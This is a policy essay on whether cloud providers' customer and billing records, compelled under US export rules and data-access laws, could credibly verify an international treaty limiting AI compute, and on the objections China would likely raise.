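# Cloud-provider records as evidence between rival AI powers: reciprocity and credibility

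## What cloud providers know about their customers and what Washington can compel

Cloud-provider records are the files that companies renting out computing power keep on their customers. They show who the customer is, what contract it signed, how many chips it reserved and for how many hours, where the chips are, and who paid. People who work on international limits to artificial intelligence have become interested in these records because AI compute (the specialized chips used to train and run AI models, and the processing they deliver) is easier to count than ideas or software. An agreement to limit AI development would need evidence of who uses how much compute. Governments could declare their own figures, but their rivals would want some way to check them.

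American companies hold some of the records that could help verify limits on AI development. The largest cloud firms, or hyperscalers, include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle in the United States and Alibaba in China, and Chinese AI companies have been renting American-designed chips in data centers outside China. Washington can force companies under its jurisdiction to hand over what they know about such customers, but it is also China's main rival in AI, which makes it an awkward source of evidence about China. As of December 2026, no treaty limits AI development and no international body exists to verify one, so any claim about how a treaty or such a body would handle these records rests on law, precedent or incentives.

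Suppose a Chinese AI company wants a thousand Nvidia H100 chips for three months. Its Singapore subsidiary rents them from an American provider with a data center in Malaysia, and the company's engineers log in from Hangzhou. Through this remote access, the company uses the chips without possessing them. The provider keeps its usual file on the customer, and a US agency obtains it some months later. The case is invented, but the geography is realistic. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes Megaspeed as a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. A photograph in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) shows a large Megaspeed data center under construction in Kota Tinggi, Malaysia.

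### What the file holds and what it lacks

A provider keeps most of its records because it has to bill its customers. In the Malaysian case it would know the name of the Singapore subsidiary, the person who signed, the thousand chips reserved, the start and end dates, the building, and the bank account used to pay. It would probably also have the network addresses the engineers logged in from.

An analyst can use billing records alone to calculate the maximum amount of computation a customer could have done. A thousand H100 chips running around the clock for 90 days make 2.16 million chip-hours. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the rental could have delivered at most 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about twice that in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that some developers use. Real training runs operate well below peak speed.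 If a treaty limited a single training run to 10²⁶ operations, the bill would show that this rental alone could not have exceeded the limit.

If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, the bill would show only that the customer could have exceeded it, not that it did. The customer might have spent the three months training one large model, training fifty small ones, or running a chatbot. A provider that rents out whole machines leaves the customer in charge of the operating system and everything that runs on it, and normally has no business reason to find out what the computation is for. So the provider's records usually omit the purpose of the work, which would matter most under a limit on AI development.

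The provider's records also often fail to identify the real customer. For example, if the provider's contract is with a Singapore shell company that has a local director and an owner who appears nowhere in the paperwork, the file may be entirely accurate and still not show that the real customer is in Hangzhou.

### From a record to a finding

Cloud data would pass through several people between the provider and an international body, and each would make something new out of what they received.

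A provider's records might show that subsidiary S reserved a thousand H100s from March to May. The provider's compliance staff use these records to write a report to their government, but they have to make judgments that aren't in the billing data, such as that S has a Chinese parent. US officials may then combine the report with intelligence and their own reading of events to claim that a Chinese company trained a model above the agreed limit and that Beijing knew. An international body, if one existed, would hear China's answer, apply a standard of proof and issue a finding on whether China had broken its obligations.

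The billing lines list chips and dates. The government adds most of the accusation in its claim, including the purpose of the computation and the Chinese state's responsibility for it, and the provider may know neither. A body that received only the claim would struggle to tell whether the record was false or the government had drawn a bad inference from a sound one. With the underlying record, it could at least retrace how the government reached its claim.

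Compelled data is information that Washington obtains by law, license condition or order. Officials have several ways to compel it, which differ in who must disclose what, and when.

### The 2024 proposal for customer checks

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have long required banks to establish who their customers are and who ultimately owns them. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce proposed a similar duty for cloud companies. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American providers, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of every foreign customer before opening an account.

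The minimum file included the customer's name and address, the places from which it would use the service, the jurisdiction under whose laws it was organized, its beneficial owners, its means and source of payment, an email address and telephone number, and the network addresses used to reach or administer the account, with dates and times. Providers would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. One stated aim was to make it easier for law enforcement to request them.

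The list is a poor fit for a compute treaty because it covers customers' identity in detail but has no entry for chips reserved, hours used or type of work. A separate section of the proposal, on reporting the training of large AI models, would have come closer to what a treaty needs, but it applied only to models that could help with malicious cyber activity.

The ownership test was also hard to apply in some cases. A beneficial owner was an individual who either exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25 percent of it. If five people each held 20 percent, none would meet the ownership threshold, and the provider would have to work out who exercised substantial control, which is much harder to determine from a registration document. Because the definition covered individuals, it also differed from the test in later US rules, which is based on where the customer's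 ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

The rule was still only a proposal in March 2025, when AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, collected its copy. By then President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the two orders the rule would have carried out. The proposal is useful here as a detailed example of what a government might ask providers to record, but it is not evidence that American hyperscalers hold verified ownership files on all their foreign customers.

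### January 2026: lists of remote users as the price of a license

The powers that did take effect came through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) came into force on January 15, 2026. Until then, the Bureau presumed it would deny licenses to ship advanced AI chips to China. Under the revised policy, it reviews applications case by case for chips below a certain level of computing power, such as Nvidia's H200, when they go from the United States to users in China or Macau.

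In exchange, the applicant must give the Bureau a list of any intended remote users of the chips who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. It must also describe the KYC procedures of the company receiving the chips. If that company rents the chips out, the applicant must verify that neither the company nor its customers will pass on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained on the chips to users not named in the application, unless the Bureau authorizes it.

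The route this information takes is worth following. The company receiving the chips may well be a Chinese cloud provider. It tells the American exporter who its remote customers will be, and the exporter tells the Bureau. So there is already a channel through which a Chinese company's customer list can reach Washington, and it works because the Chinese company wants the chips. (Whether Chinese law allows the transfer is a separate matter, which turns on blocking laws.)

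Such a list of users is weak evidence because the applicant writes it before the chips ship, knowing which answers would get the application rejected. It states who is expected to use the chips and doesn't show who logged in six months later. The Bureau is much stricter about the hardware. An independent laboratory with no financial stake in the deal must test samples of every shipment to confirm that the chips are as powerful as the exporter says and no more. The list of users gets no comparable outside check. The Bureau only undertakes to routinely confirm relevant parts of the certification by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. The laboratory would not look very neutral to Beijing either, because it must have its headquarters in the United States and the Bureau can revoke its qualification at any time and for any reason.

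There will also be few lists. The Bureau expected the change to add about 100 license applications a year. The policy doesn't help in the Malaysian case, because it covers chips that go to China itself. The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere.

### November 2026: a license for renting at a distance

For most of the cloud era, American export law did not cover renting computing power to Chinese customers. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and repeated that view in 2014. A data center operator in Malaysia could lawfully let a Chinese company use chips that would have required a license to ship to that company.

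The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The owner or operator of a data center that bought its chips for other customers also needs a license if it later starts serving Chinese ones on that scale. Knowledge in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a provider cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

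*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Morrison Foerster's reading of the rule, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the measure of a chip's power in US export controls. It is the chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, which allows comparison of chips that work at different precisions. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000 and lowers the number to about 333. It would take about 571 chips at the January policy's TPP ceiling of 21,000.

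These numbers are small by industry standards. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI was running a cluster of about 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times the threshold. The thousand chips in the Malaysian case come to 15.8 million units and would need a license, though seven hundred would not.

A customer could try to get around that by renting 700 chips in each of many places, but the drafters anticipated this and added up capacity across linked data centers. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. This aggregation rule probably works better against distributed training than against running models at large scale. To train one large model across several sites, a customer has to link them, so their capacity counts together. But separate sites can each run a finished model for their own users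 with no link between them. The parties to a treaty might want to limit both activities.

It is also somewhat unclear how the rule counts computing power. In the preamble, the Bureau refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. This matters because ten unrelated Chinese customers with a hundred chips each could count as ten small cases or as one large one. The law firm lists the threshold and the aggregation method among the points companies should consider commenting on, and the comment period runs until January 19, 2027.

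Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". As of December 2026, nobody can say how much information this part of the rule will produce, because providers may apply for licenses, bring those customers below the threshold, or drop them.

If many providers drop their Chinese customers, the rule will have reduced the supply of evidence. Its stated purpose, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) Denying access conflicts with verification, because a Chinese company's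 activity appears in an American provider's records only while it rents from that provider. If the company moves to Chinese chips in a Chinese data center, the records of its later activity will be in China.

Federal rules should, however, improve providers' records on the customers who remain. The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip foundries to look closely into who their customers are and whether anyone in China or the other listed countries owns or controls them, even through intermediaries. Ordinary provider records are weakest on ownership, which providers don't need to investigate for billing, but the risk of penalties for missing a Chinese parent company gives them a reason to do so.

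Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users, are exempt from the license requirement. The exemption leaves a gap in coverage because these systems run on the same kinds of chips as other AI. A provider whose records show chips and hours but not purpose would have trouble proving that an exempt customer had used the chips only for recommendations.

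### Reports from five countries

The second part of the November rule now requires exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Chips for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if reports are filed. The exemption does not cover the end-use license, so an American provider in Malaysia that rents a thousand chips to a Chinese customer would still need that license.

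The value of the reports depends on who files them and what they cover. Stan writes that the US-headquartered companies file them every month, while Morrison Foerster places the duty on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. The law firm's reading probably deserves more weight on a point of legal duty, though the two can overlap, since a hyperscaler that ships its own servers to its own data center is both a US-headquartered company and the exporter. A chip seller knows how many chips went to which address, but only the cloud company knows who rented them afterward. If the reports come from sellers, they will amount to an inventory of American-owned chips in five countries, which would help in checking totals but show almost nothing about what a Chinese customer did.

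Unlike the lists of intended users, a standing report arrives on a schedule, whether or not anyone is under suspicion. A company that filed the same form every month for two years before a dispute began could hardly have shaped the early filings to fit an accusation that nobody had yet made. A series of reports also exposes sudden changes, such as 5,000 chips that appear in March's total and are gone in April's. But the reports contain only what the form covers, so officials won't learn who the end customers are if it has no line for them.

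The reports also depend on governments outside the rivalry. Commerce has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face import restrictions and a lower standing in the American export control system. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported Malaysia's position two days after the rule appeared. Malaysia has a lot to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. Singapore was still assessing the impact, according to Garekar. Cooperation under such pressure may produce complete reports, but they would not look like a voluntary contribution from a neutral state.

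Who wrote the rule may matter for the same reason. The Bureau announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president, had written it, and Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen with a Bureau rule. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier deployments serving Chinese companies were legal. A foreign reader has some grounds for treating the data as the product of a national security policy, and the Chinese government's objections start from that view.

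### Orders for records held abroad

License conditions and standing reports give the government only the information it has asked for. To see the logs themselves, investigators need an order for a particular provider and customer. The main statute for such orders is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which covers companies that offer storage or processing to the public over a network. That description fits chip rental well.

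The Act sets a higher bar for more revealing material. An agency can use a subpoena to get basic subscriber information: name, address, times and lengths of sessions, type of service, network address and means of payment. To get other records about the customer, which would probably include detailed logs of chip use, investigators must show a judge specific facts that make the records relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. They generally need a warrant based on probable cause to get the customer's stored content, such as training code or the model itself. A court can forbid the provider to tell the customer about any of these demands.

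For some years it was unclear whether the Act covered data on servers in other countries. Microsoft refused to hand over emails that it kept in Ireland, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court before Congress settled it with the CLOUD Act of 2018. That law requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored, so the location of the data center in the Malaysian case would not protect the file. The CLOUD Act also lets Washington sign agreements, as it has with Britain and Australia but not China, that allow foreign governments to send orders directly to American providers.

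Data obtained through such an order are closer to the original record than any other compelled data. They are retrospective and specific, and with a warrant, investigators could even obtain the missing information about purpose, because training code shows fairly plainly what it is for. Unlike the monthly reports, however, these data are subject to selection, because American investigators choose whom to look at and US officials would choose which results to pass on. Logs from one Chinese customer could be genuine and still give a false picture if officials had left out the files of ten others, or of American companies doing the same thing.

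Court orders and warrants under the Act are also limited to criminal investigations. If a Chinese company exceeded a treaty limit, that would not in itself be a crime in the United States unless Congress made it one, so investigators would need another offense to pursue. The most likely is an export control violation, which is criminal if willful, and the November rule has widened the range of conduct that can violate the controls. A Chinese company that broke a treaty without breaking American export law might be beyond the reach of these orders.

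Export rules also differ from the CLOUD Act in applying to chips rather than companies. A Malaysian provider with no business or presence in America comes under the November rule if its data center is full of Nvidia hardware, but a court order would do little against it. If the Chinese company in the example had rented from such a provider, Washington would have little leverage beyond the threat to cut off the provider's future chips, and would learn largely what the provider chose to write in a license application.

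## The case for provider records as a check on state declarations

Proposals for cloud companies to help oversee AI focused mostly on what the US government could learn from American companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the government model rules for compute providers on those it applies to banks. A provider would add up each customer's chip-hours, which it already counts for billing, and convert them into a total number of operations. Warnings might go off at 50 and 80 percent of a threshold. A customer who reached the threshold would have to pass identity and ownership checks or lose access, and the provider would report any customer matching a high-risk profile to the government. Microsoft had already called for a similar scheme.

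*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. A provider acts as a securer when it protects customers' models from theft, a record keeper when it holds information about who used how much compute, a verifier when it checks what customers have told it about their identity or work, and an enforcer when it cuts off customers who break the rules. An agreement between rival states would probably rely on record keeping, because providers already do it and it doesn't require them to police anyone for a foreign government.

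Provider records could serve a similar purpose under a treaty. Suppose China made a state declaration, a formal statement to its treaty partners of the compute it controls, including what its companies rent abroad. If the declaration left out the thousand chips in Malaysia, the American provider's file would contradict it.

### What Washington did with the idea

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, adopted part of the proposal. It told the Commerce Department to make providers report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it led to the 2024 proposal for customer checks. The order lasted only until January 2025, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that it showed reporting by cloud providers to be workable, though nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if someone were trying to cheat.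 Calling it workable seems generous, because the duty to report foreign customers was still only a proposed rule when the order ended.

The November 2026 rule on remote access requires providers to check who their customers are, but as part of a restriction that the idea's originators had advised against. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the Bureau of Industry and Security, Heim and Egan (2023) recommended refusing large amounts of compute only to companies on the Entity List, the Bureau's list of foreign organizations that need special licenses. They wanted the Bureau to monitor everyone else, and to restrict whole countries only if AI models proved seriously dangerous. They warned that a broad ban would drive customers to less regulated providers and deprive the United States of intelligence about what those customers were doing.

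The thresholds are also far apart. Heim and Egan supported the order's figure of 10²⁶ operations, which they estimated would take at least 48,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40 percent of peak speed. The November rule starts to apply at about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size, running at the same percentage of peak speed, would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

### Why anyone would believe the records

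Heim and colleagues list several reasons besides billing for providers to keep customer data, such as detecting fraud, maintaining the service and meeting ordinary legal duties. None of these reasons involves a treaty, so the people who make the records have no motive to slant them.

Courts reason in much the same way. American rules of evidence generally exclude written statements by people who don't testify, but make an exception for records that a business routinely keeps. But in Palmer v. Hoffman (1943), the Supreme Court refused to apply an earlier version of that exception to a statement that a railroad had taken from its engineer after a crossing accident, because the statement was mainly useful for litigation and had little to do with running trains. By that logic, the billing lines for the Malaysian rental would count as routine records, while the report that the provider's compliance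 staff later wrote for the Bureau would be closer to the engineer's statement.

The quantities would also be hard to fake. Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find billing data very difficult or impossible to alter, although they can fake much of the identity information they give. The provider could alter its own books, but it would have to alter many of them. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, the Malaysian rental would have cost $10.8 million. To invent it, the provider would need an invoice, a bank receipt, revenue that its auditors accepted and a matching power bill. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a thousand of them could use 1.5 gigawatt-hours in three months. To hide a real rental, the provider would have to remove the same evidence.

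These cross-checks protect some entries much better than others, though. If the provider moved a rental from one customer's name to another's, the power bill and total revenue would stay the same. Only the contract, invoice and payment would differ, and a shell company can supply all three. So the records are hardest to fake on the quantity of computing and easiest to fake on the customer's identity, which an accusation against a particular country depends on. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that companies can forge export documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. They propose audits of the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to customers, but rate them as only moderately effective, and the United States has no system yet for accrediting the auditors.

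Another advantage is that the records show how much computing a customer used without revealing what it made. Egan and Heim designed their scheme so that providers would never need to look at code or data. An order can still hint at its purpose. Large training runs need linked chips, so an order for tens of thousands on one very fast network suggests training. Heim and colleagues treat such signs as grounds for further questions, not as proof.

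The last argument for provider records concerns the provider's incentives. Heim and colleagues worry most about providers that own an AI developer or partner closely with one, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, because both companies gain if the provider reports falsely. An American provider with a Chinese customer is in nearly the opposite position. It answers to the US government rather than its customer's, and the US government will punish it for covering up.

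I think this is right as far as it goes, but the provider still wants its $10.8 million.

American banks had a similar conflict of interest, and they largely ignored their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 until 1985. Egan and Heim recount that reporting rose sharply only after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, and that customers also became more evasive. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, one of them an executive, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers. Fear of penalties probably does more than nationality to keep a provider honest.

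### Declaring ownership and declaring use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that could include provider records. Organizations that own or use large amounts of AI compute, including cloud providers and AI companies, would declare which clusters they own and what they use them for. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips over several months, so the Malaysian rental would probably fall just below that threshold. A verifier would check that the declared work happened as described and complied with the rules. It would also look for undeclared work on declared clusters and for undeclared clusters.

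Baker and colleagues consider declarations of use far more sensitive than declarations of ownership. A declaration of use would contain model weights, training data and code, which are an AI company's most valuable assets, and a rival who stole them could use them at once. Baker and colleagues therefore want companies to submit such declarations only through technology that lets a verifier test the material without seeing it. A declaration of ownership mostly describes data centers. An enemy could use it to pick military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

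Provider records fall somewhere between the two. They contain no weights or code, but they show which company rented how much computing power and when. A rival could use them to estimate when a new model was coming and how large it might be.

The records would be most useful for comparing what owners and users declare. If a provider declared 20,000 chips and its customers declared work that would occupy only 14,000, its billing records should show who had the other 6,000. The records would do little to help find a secret cluster, which would not appear in any cooperating provider's books, and they couldn't confirm that a customer had trained the model it described. Baker and colleagues also treat a cloud company's declarations as claims that need checking. Their six main layers of verification rely on hardware, sensors and people, and none consists of company records.

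A cloud company or its host government should usually notice a violation on its own machines before an international verifier does. If it reports the violation, suspicion falls on the customer; otherwise, suspicion falls on the provider or the host government. The risk of being suspected would discourage cover-ups, but it could also push an American provider to report a Chinese customer on weak evidence, since a false alarm would do the provider less harm than silence.

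### When the reader is a rival government

Egan and Heim had in mind a regulator with power over the provider. Heim and colleagues say that providers would need oversight too, including investigations, spot checks, and perhaps revocable licenses. Beijing could impose none of this on an American company. It would receive whatever Washington chose to pass on, and would largely have to trust the provider to be honest.

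A rival state has fairly good reason to trust a provider's original billing entries, because a provider that wants to be paid has a motive to make them accurate. That motive doesn't protect the entries afterward. Someone could have edited an entry made in March, or chosen which entries to hand over, before the records reached Beijing in October.

Some cross-checking would still be possible because the customer has records too. China could order the company in Hangzhou to produce its contract, invoices and bank transfers, and compare them with the American file. It could often find out privately whether an accusation was true, so the United States would run a real risk of being caught if it invented a rental. Other treaty members would find it harder to judge, because they would see an American ledger and perhaps a conflicting Chinese one, with no power to audit either company.

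Confidentiality is a weaker argument for provider records between rivals than within one country, because chip-hour figures that a domestic regulator would consider harmless are useful intelligence to a competitor. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that governments would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained. They cite China's 2017 law requiring companies to assist its intelligence services, and US surveillance orders in 2022 that covered at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

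The weakest premise is the provider's independence from its customer. An American company has little reason to protect a Chinese customer, but it has good reason to please the government making the accusation. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, explains that the operators' nationality gives Washington leverage over chips that are already abroad, while for other countries it means that a data center on their own soil may still be subject to foreign legal authority. A Chinese reader could reasonably worry more that American providers would exaggerate violations than that they would hide them.

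The original proposals would add to that worry. Egan and Heim's suggested signs of a high-risk customer include owners, directors or network addresses in a "country of concern", so a Chinese company could trigger a report for work that an American company did unnoticed. Heim and Egan's submission also lists "leverage over adversaries" among the things the United States would lose by restricting access too broadly. That was a sensible way to persuade an American export control agency, but it makes the scheme hard to present to Beijing as a neutral source of facts.

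### The authors' plans for other countries

All three texts call for international alignment, mainly because customers could otherwise move to countries with looser rules. A customer could also split its work among several providers so that none saw the total. Heim and Egan suggested that providers use cryptography to compare customer lists, which would reveal only the customers using large amounts of compute at more than one provider.

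Their submission also contains the idea closest to a check on state declarations. American providers would tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute customers in each region had contracted for. A treaty body could compare these totals with what governments declared, without seeing individual customers' files. But the regional totals depend on where providers think their customers are, so the Malaysian rental might well appear under Singapore.

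Egan and Heim's model for a permanent institution is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It sets standards that members write into their own laws, and it publishes lists of countries that fall short. China has been a member since 2007, so rivals can evidently accept common rules for checking customers. However, the Task Force does not collect banks' customer files, and a similar body for compute could align what providers must record without letting any country see another's records. Egan and Heim's first candidates for cooperation were also mostly American allies, including European countries and Japan.

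For close allies who objected to American companies reporting on their citizens, Heim and colleagues suggested that providers instead report to the government of the customer's home country, which might then share some information with the US government. If this were extended to China, American providers would send their files on Chinese companies to the Chinese government. That would remove one Chinese objection, but it would also give the Chinese government control of the evidence that could contradict its own declaration.

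They also considered a "club" in which countries would get advanced chips only if they accepted the oversight rules. The club would work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead in chips, and recent experience suggests it would be hard to sustain politically. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide, tiered licensing system for chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau announced that May, amid protests from industry and US partners, that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

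Heim and colleagues say that they did not explore the international side in detail, especially the law. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and allows for an international regulator that would itself require customer checks, with oversight bodies inspecting providers' records and usage logs. If providers reported directly to this regulator, their records would not pass through Washington, which would address much of the suspicion about selection and editing. But governments would have to let a foreign body inspect companies that hold some of their most sensitive commercial data.

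## China's case against evidence compelled by the United States

Chinese officials often attack American export controls, but their statements about chip rules in 2026 concern trade, sovereignty and who gets the hardware, not verification. One has to infer how they would treat a provider's billing file as evidence from those statements, from China's published principles on data, and from how Chinese diplomats acted when an earlier treaty raised much the same problem.

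### What officials have said

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close what it saw as loopholes in its chip rules. *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports the response of Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yongqian, who said that the United States had repeatedly abused export controls under the pretext of national security and urged it to stop its discriminatory measures against China.

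China's foreign and commerce ministries both responded to the November rule on remote access the day after Washington announced it. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for applying American law to conduct outside America. According to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (Lin, 2026), he added that China would take necessary steps to protect its interests. The commerce ministry went slightly further. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), its spokesperson threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way, but also hoped to settle the matter through consultation. Neither ministry said what the countermeasures would be, and in these accounts neither mentioned customer checks,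 reports or provider records.

The foreign ministry had also responded in September to an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic. Amodei argued for a global slowdown in AI development, which would need China's cooperation, and for continued restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Guo answered that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A Global Times editorial more bluntly called the essay a Cold War playbook.

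Some Chinese commentators doubt that anyone in America means to slow down. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, on American AI companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." In the same article, Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, criticized American zero-sum thinking but said the major economies needed to coordinate. These are the views of individuals in a state-run paper, not government policy, but they suggest how Beijing might receive an American offer of a verified slowdown.

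In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for advanced chips to carry tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. The summons shows that Chinese officials regard American technology that might report on its users as a security threat, although a hidden function in a chip in China is very different from an invoice that a cloud company keeps openly in Malaysia.

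The fullest recent statement of China's general position is an arms control white paper from November 2025, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published in English. It asserts that every state has the right to jurisdiction over data and computing infrastructure within its territory, and that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions. Its passage on military AI calls for a broad international framework to govern the technology but does not discuss how to verify compliance.

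The objections below are therefore a reconstruction. Chinese officials have made many of the underlying arguments, but applying them to provider records is an inference.

### Where the data come from

If the United States presented the provider's file on the thousand chips in Malaysia to other members of a treaty, China's lawyers would probably begin by challenging its right to demand the file.

China could cite its own Global Initiative on Data Security, which it proposed in 2020. The English version in a United Nations document asks states not to obtain data located in other states through companies or individuals without those states' permission. It says police who need data from abroad should use judicial assistance or international agreements. Pekingnology's *China has promised not to ask Chinese tech companies for overseas data* points out that the foreign ministry also described the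 initiative as China's own commitment, so China can say that it asks other states only for what it has itself promised. A 2024 Chinese initiative on data flows does not address government access to data, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

The 2020 text fits the Malaysian case imperfectly. If the file sits on a Malaysian server, Washington needs Malaysia's permission, not China's. If the provider keeps its billing records in Virginia, those data aren't in another country. The Chinese wording, which China Justice Observer prints beside the English, is slightly narrower, since it bars states from going directly to companies for data abroad unless the other state's law allows it. China would do better with a different clause, under which an agreement between two states on access to data should not infringe the judicial sovereignty or data security of a third.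 That clause is more relevant because a deal between Washington and Kuala Lumpur could expose a Chinese company's records without anyone consulting China.

The best reply is that China would consent in advance if it signed a treaty that allowed members to rely on company data. China's own claims to jurisdiction abroad also weaken its complaint. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced that some goods made abroad would need a Chinese license if they contained even 0.1 percent of Chinese rare earths by value, though it suspended the rule a month later. And even if Washington had no authority to demand an invoice, the invoice could still be accurate. Negotiators could therefore probably meet the jurisdictional objection through the terms of a treaty.

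China would also argue that Washington can alter the evidence or choose which parts to release. Chinese diplomats could cite the case of the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship that the United States accused in 1993 of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none, and Washington did not apologize.

Alteration is the easier of the two problems, because Beijing could check the American file against the Chinese customer's own copies. Providers could also send an international body a cryptographic fingerprint of each month's records, a short code that doesn't reveal their contents but no longer matches if anyone edits them.

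Neither measure addresses selective disclosure, since genuine files can still mislead if officials withhold others. The only real remedy is a standing duty on providers to report every customer above a certain size, including Americans, so that officials cannot choose which records to disclose. China would have good reason to insist on this duty, but the United States would also have good reason to resist it.

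### What cooperation would cost

The argument about export controls is harder to answer. If the company in the example truthfully told its provider that its parent was in Hangzhou, the provider might cancel the contract to avoid needing a license under the November rule. If the Chinese government encouraged such candor, it would be helping the United States restrict Chinese companies. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, speaking to the Associated Press in September, asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting China's access to compute.

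The treaty could forbid its members to use verification data for trade restrictions, but Beijing could not tell whether the licensing officials had complied, because they would get the data before the treaty body did. Many countries similarly forbid their statistics offices to pass census answers to the police, but in that case the statistics office gets the data first.

A more promising answer is to reward disclosure. Under the January 2026 policy, a Chinese cloud company that names its remote users may get chips it otherwise couldn't buy. A treaty could similarly guarantee an agreed amount of compute to customers whose use is on record. But Washington would have to give up part of its present policy, and unless it does, this objection seems to me the strongest of the five.

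China could also complain that the reporting duty is one-sided. Even identical reporting laws would give the two countries formal reciprocity but not informational reciprocity, in which each side learns a comparable amount about the other. Washington would learn much more than Beijing, because Chinese AI companies have rented heavily from data centers full of American chips, while American companies have little reason to rent from Alibaba.

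Washington could respond by offering its own companies' data. American hyperscalers have much better records on American AI developers than on Chinese ones, and the US government has full legal power over both sets of records. If it required Microsoft and Amazon to report their American customers to the same international body, and on the same form, as their Chinese customers, China would gain information that it cannot easily get now. Willingness to do this is the obvious test of whether the United States wants verification in general or only information about China. It would also be a very large concession, because such records reveal a lot about coming models.

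The last objection is that the data may expose state secrets. A customer's name might reveal that a state institute was working on AI, and a sudden order for chips might reveal when it was doing so. But the customer disclosed those facts to an American company when it signed the contract, and Washington already has them, so China can no longer keep them secret from the United States.

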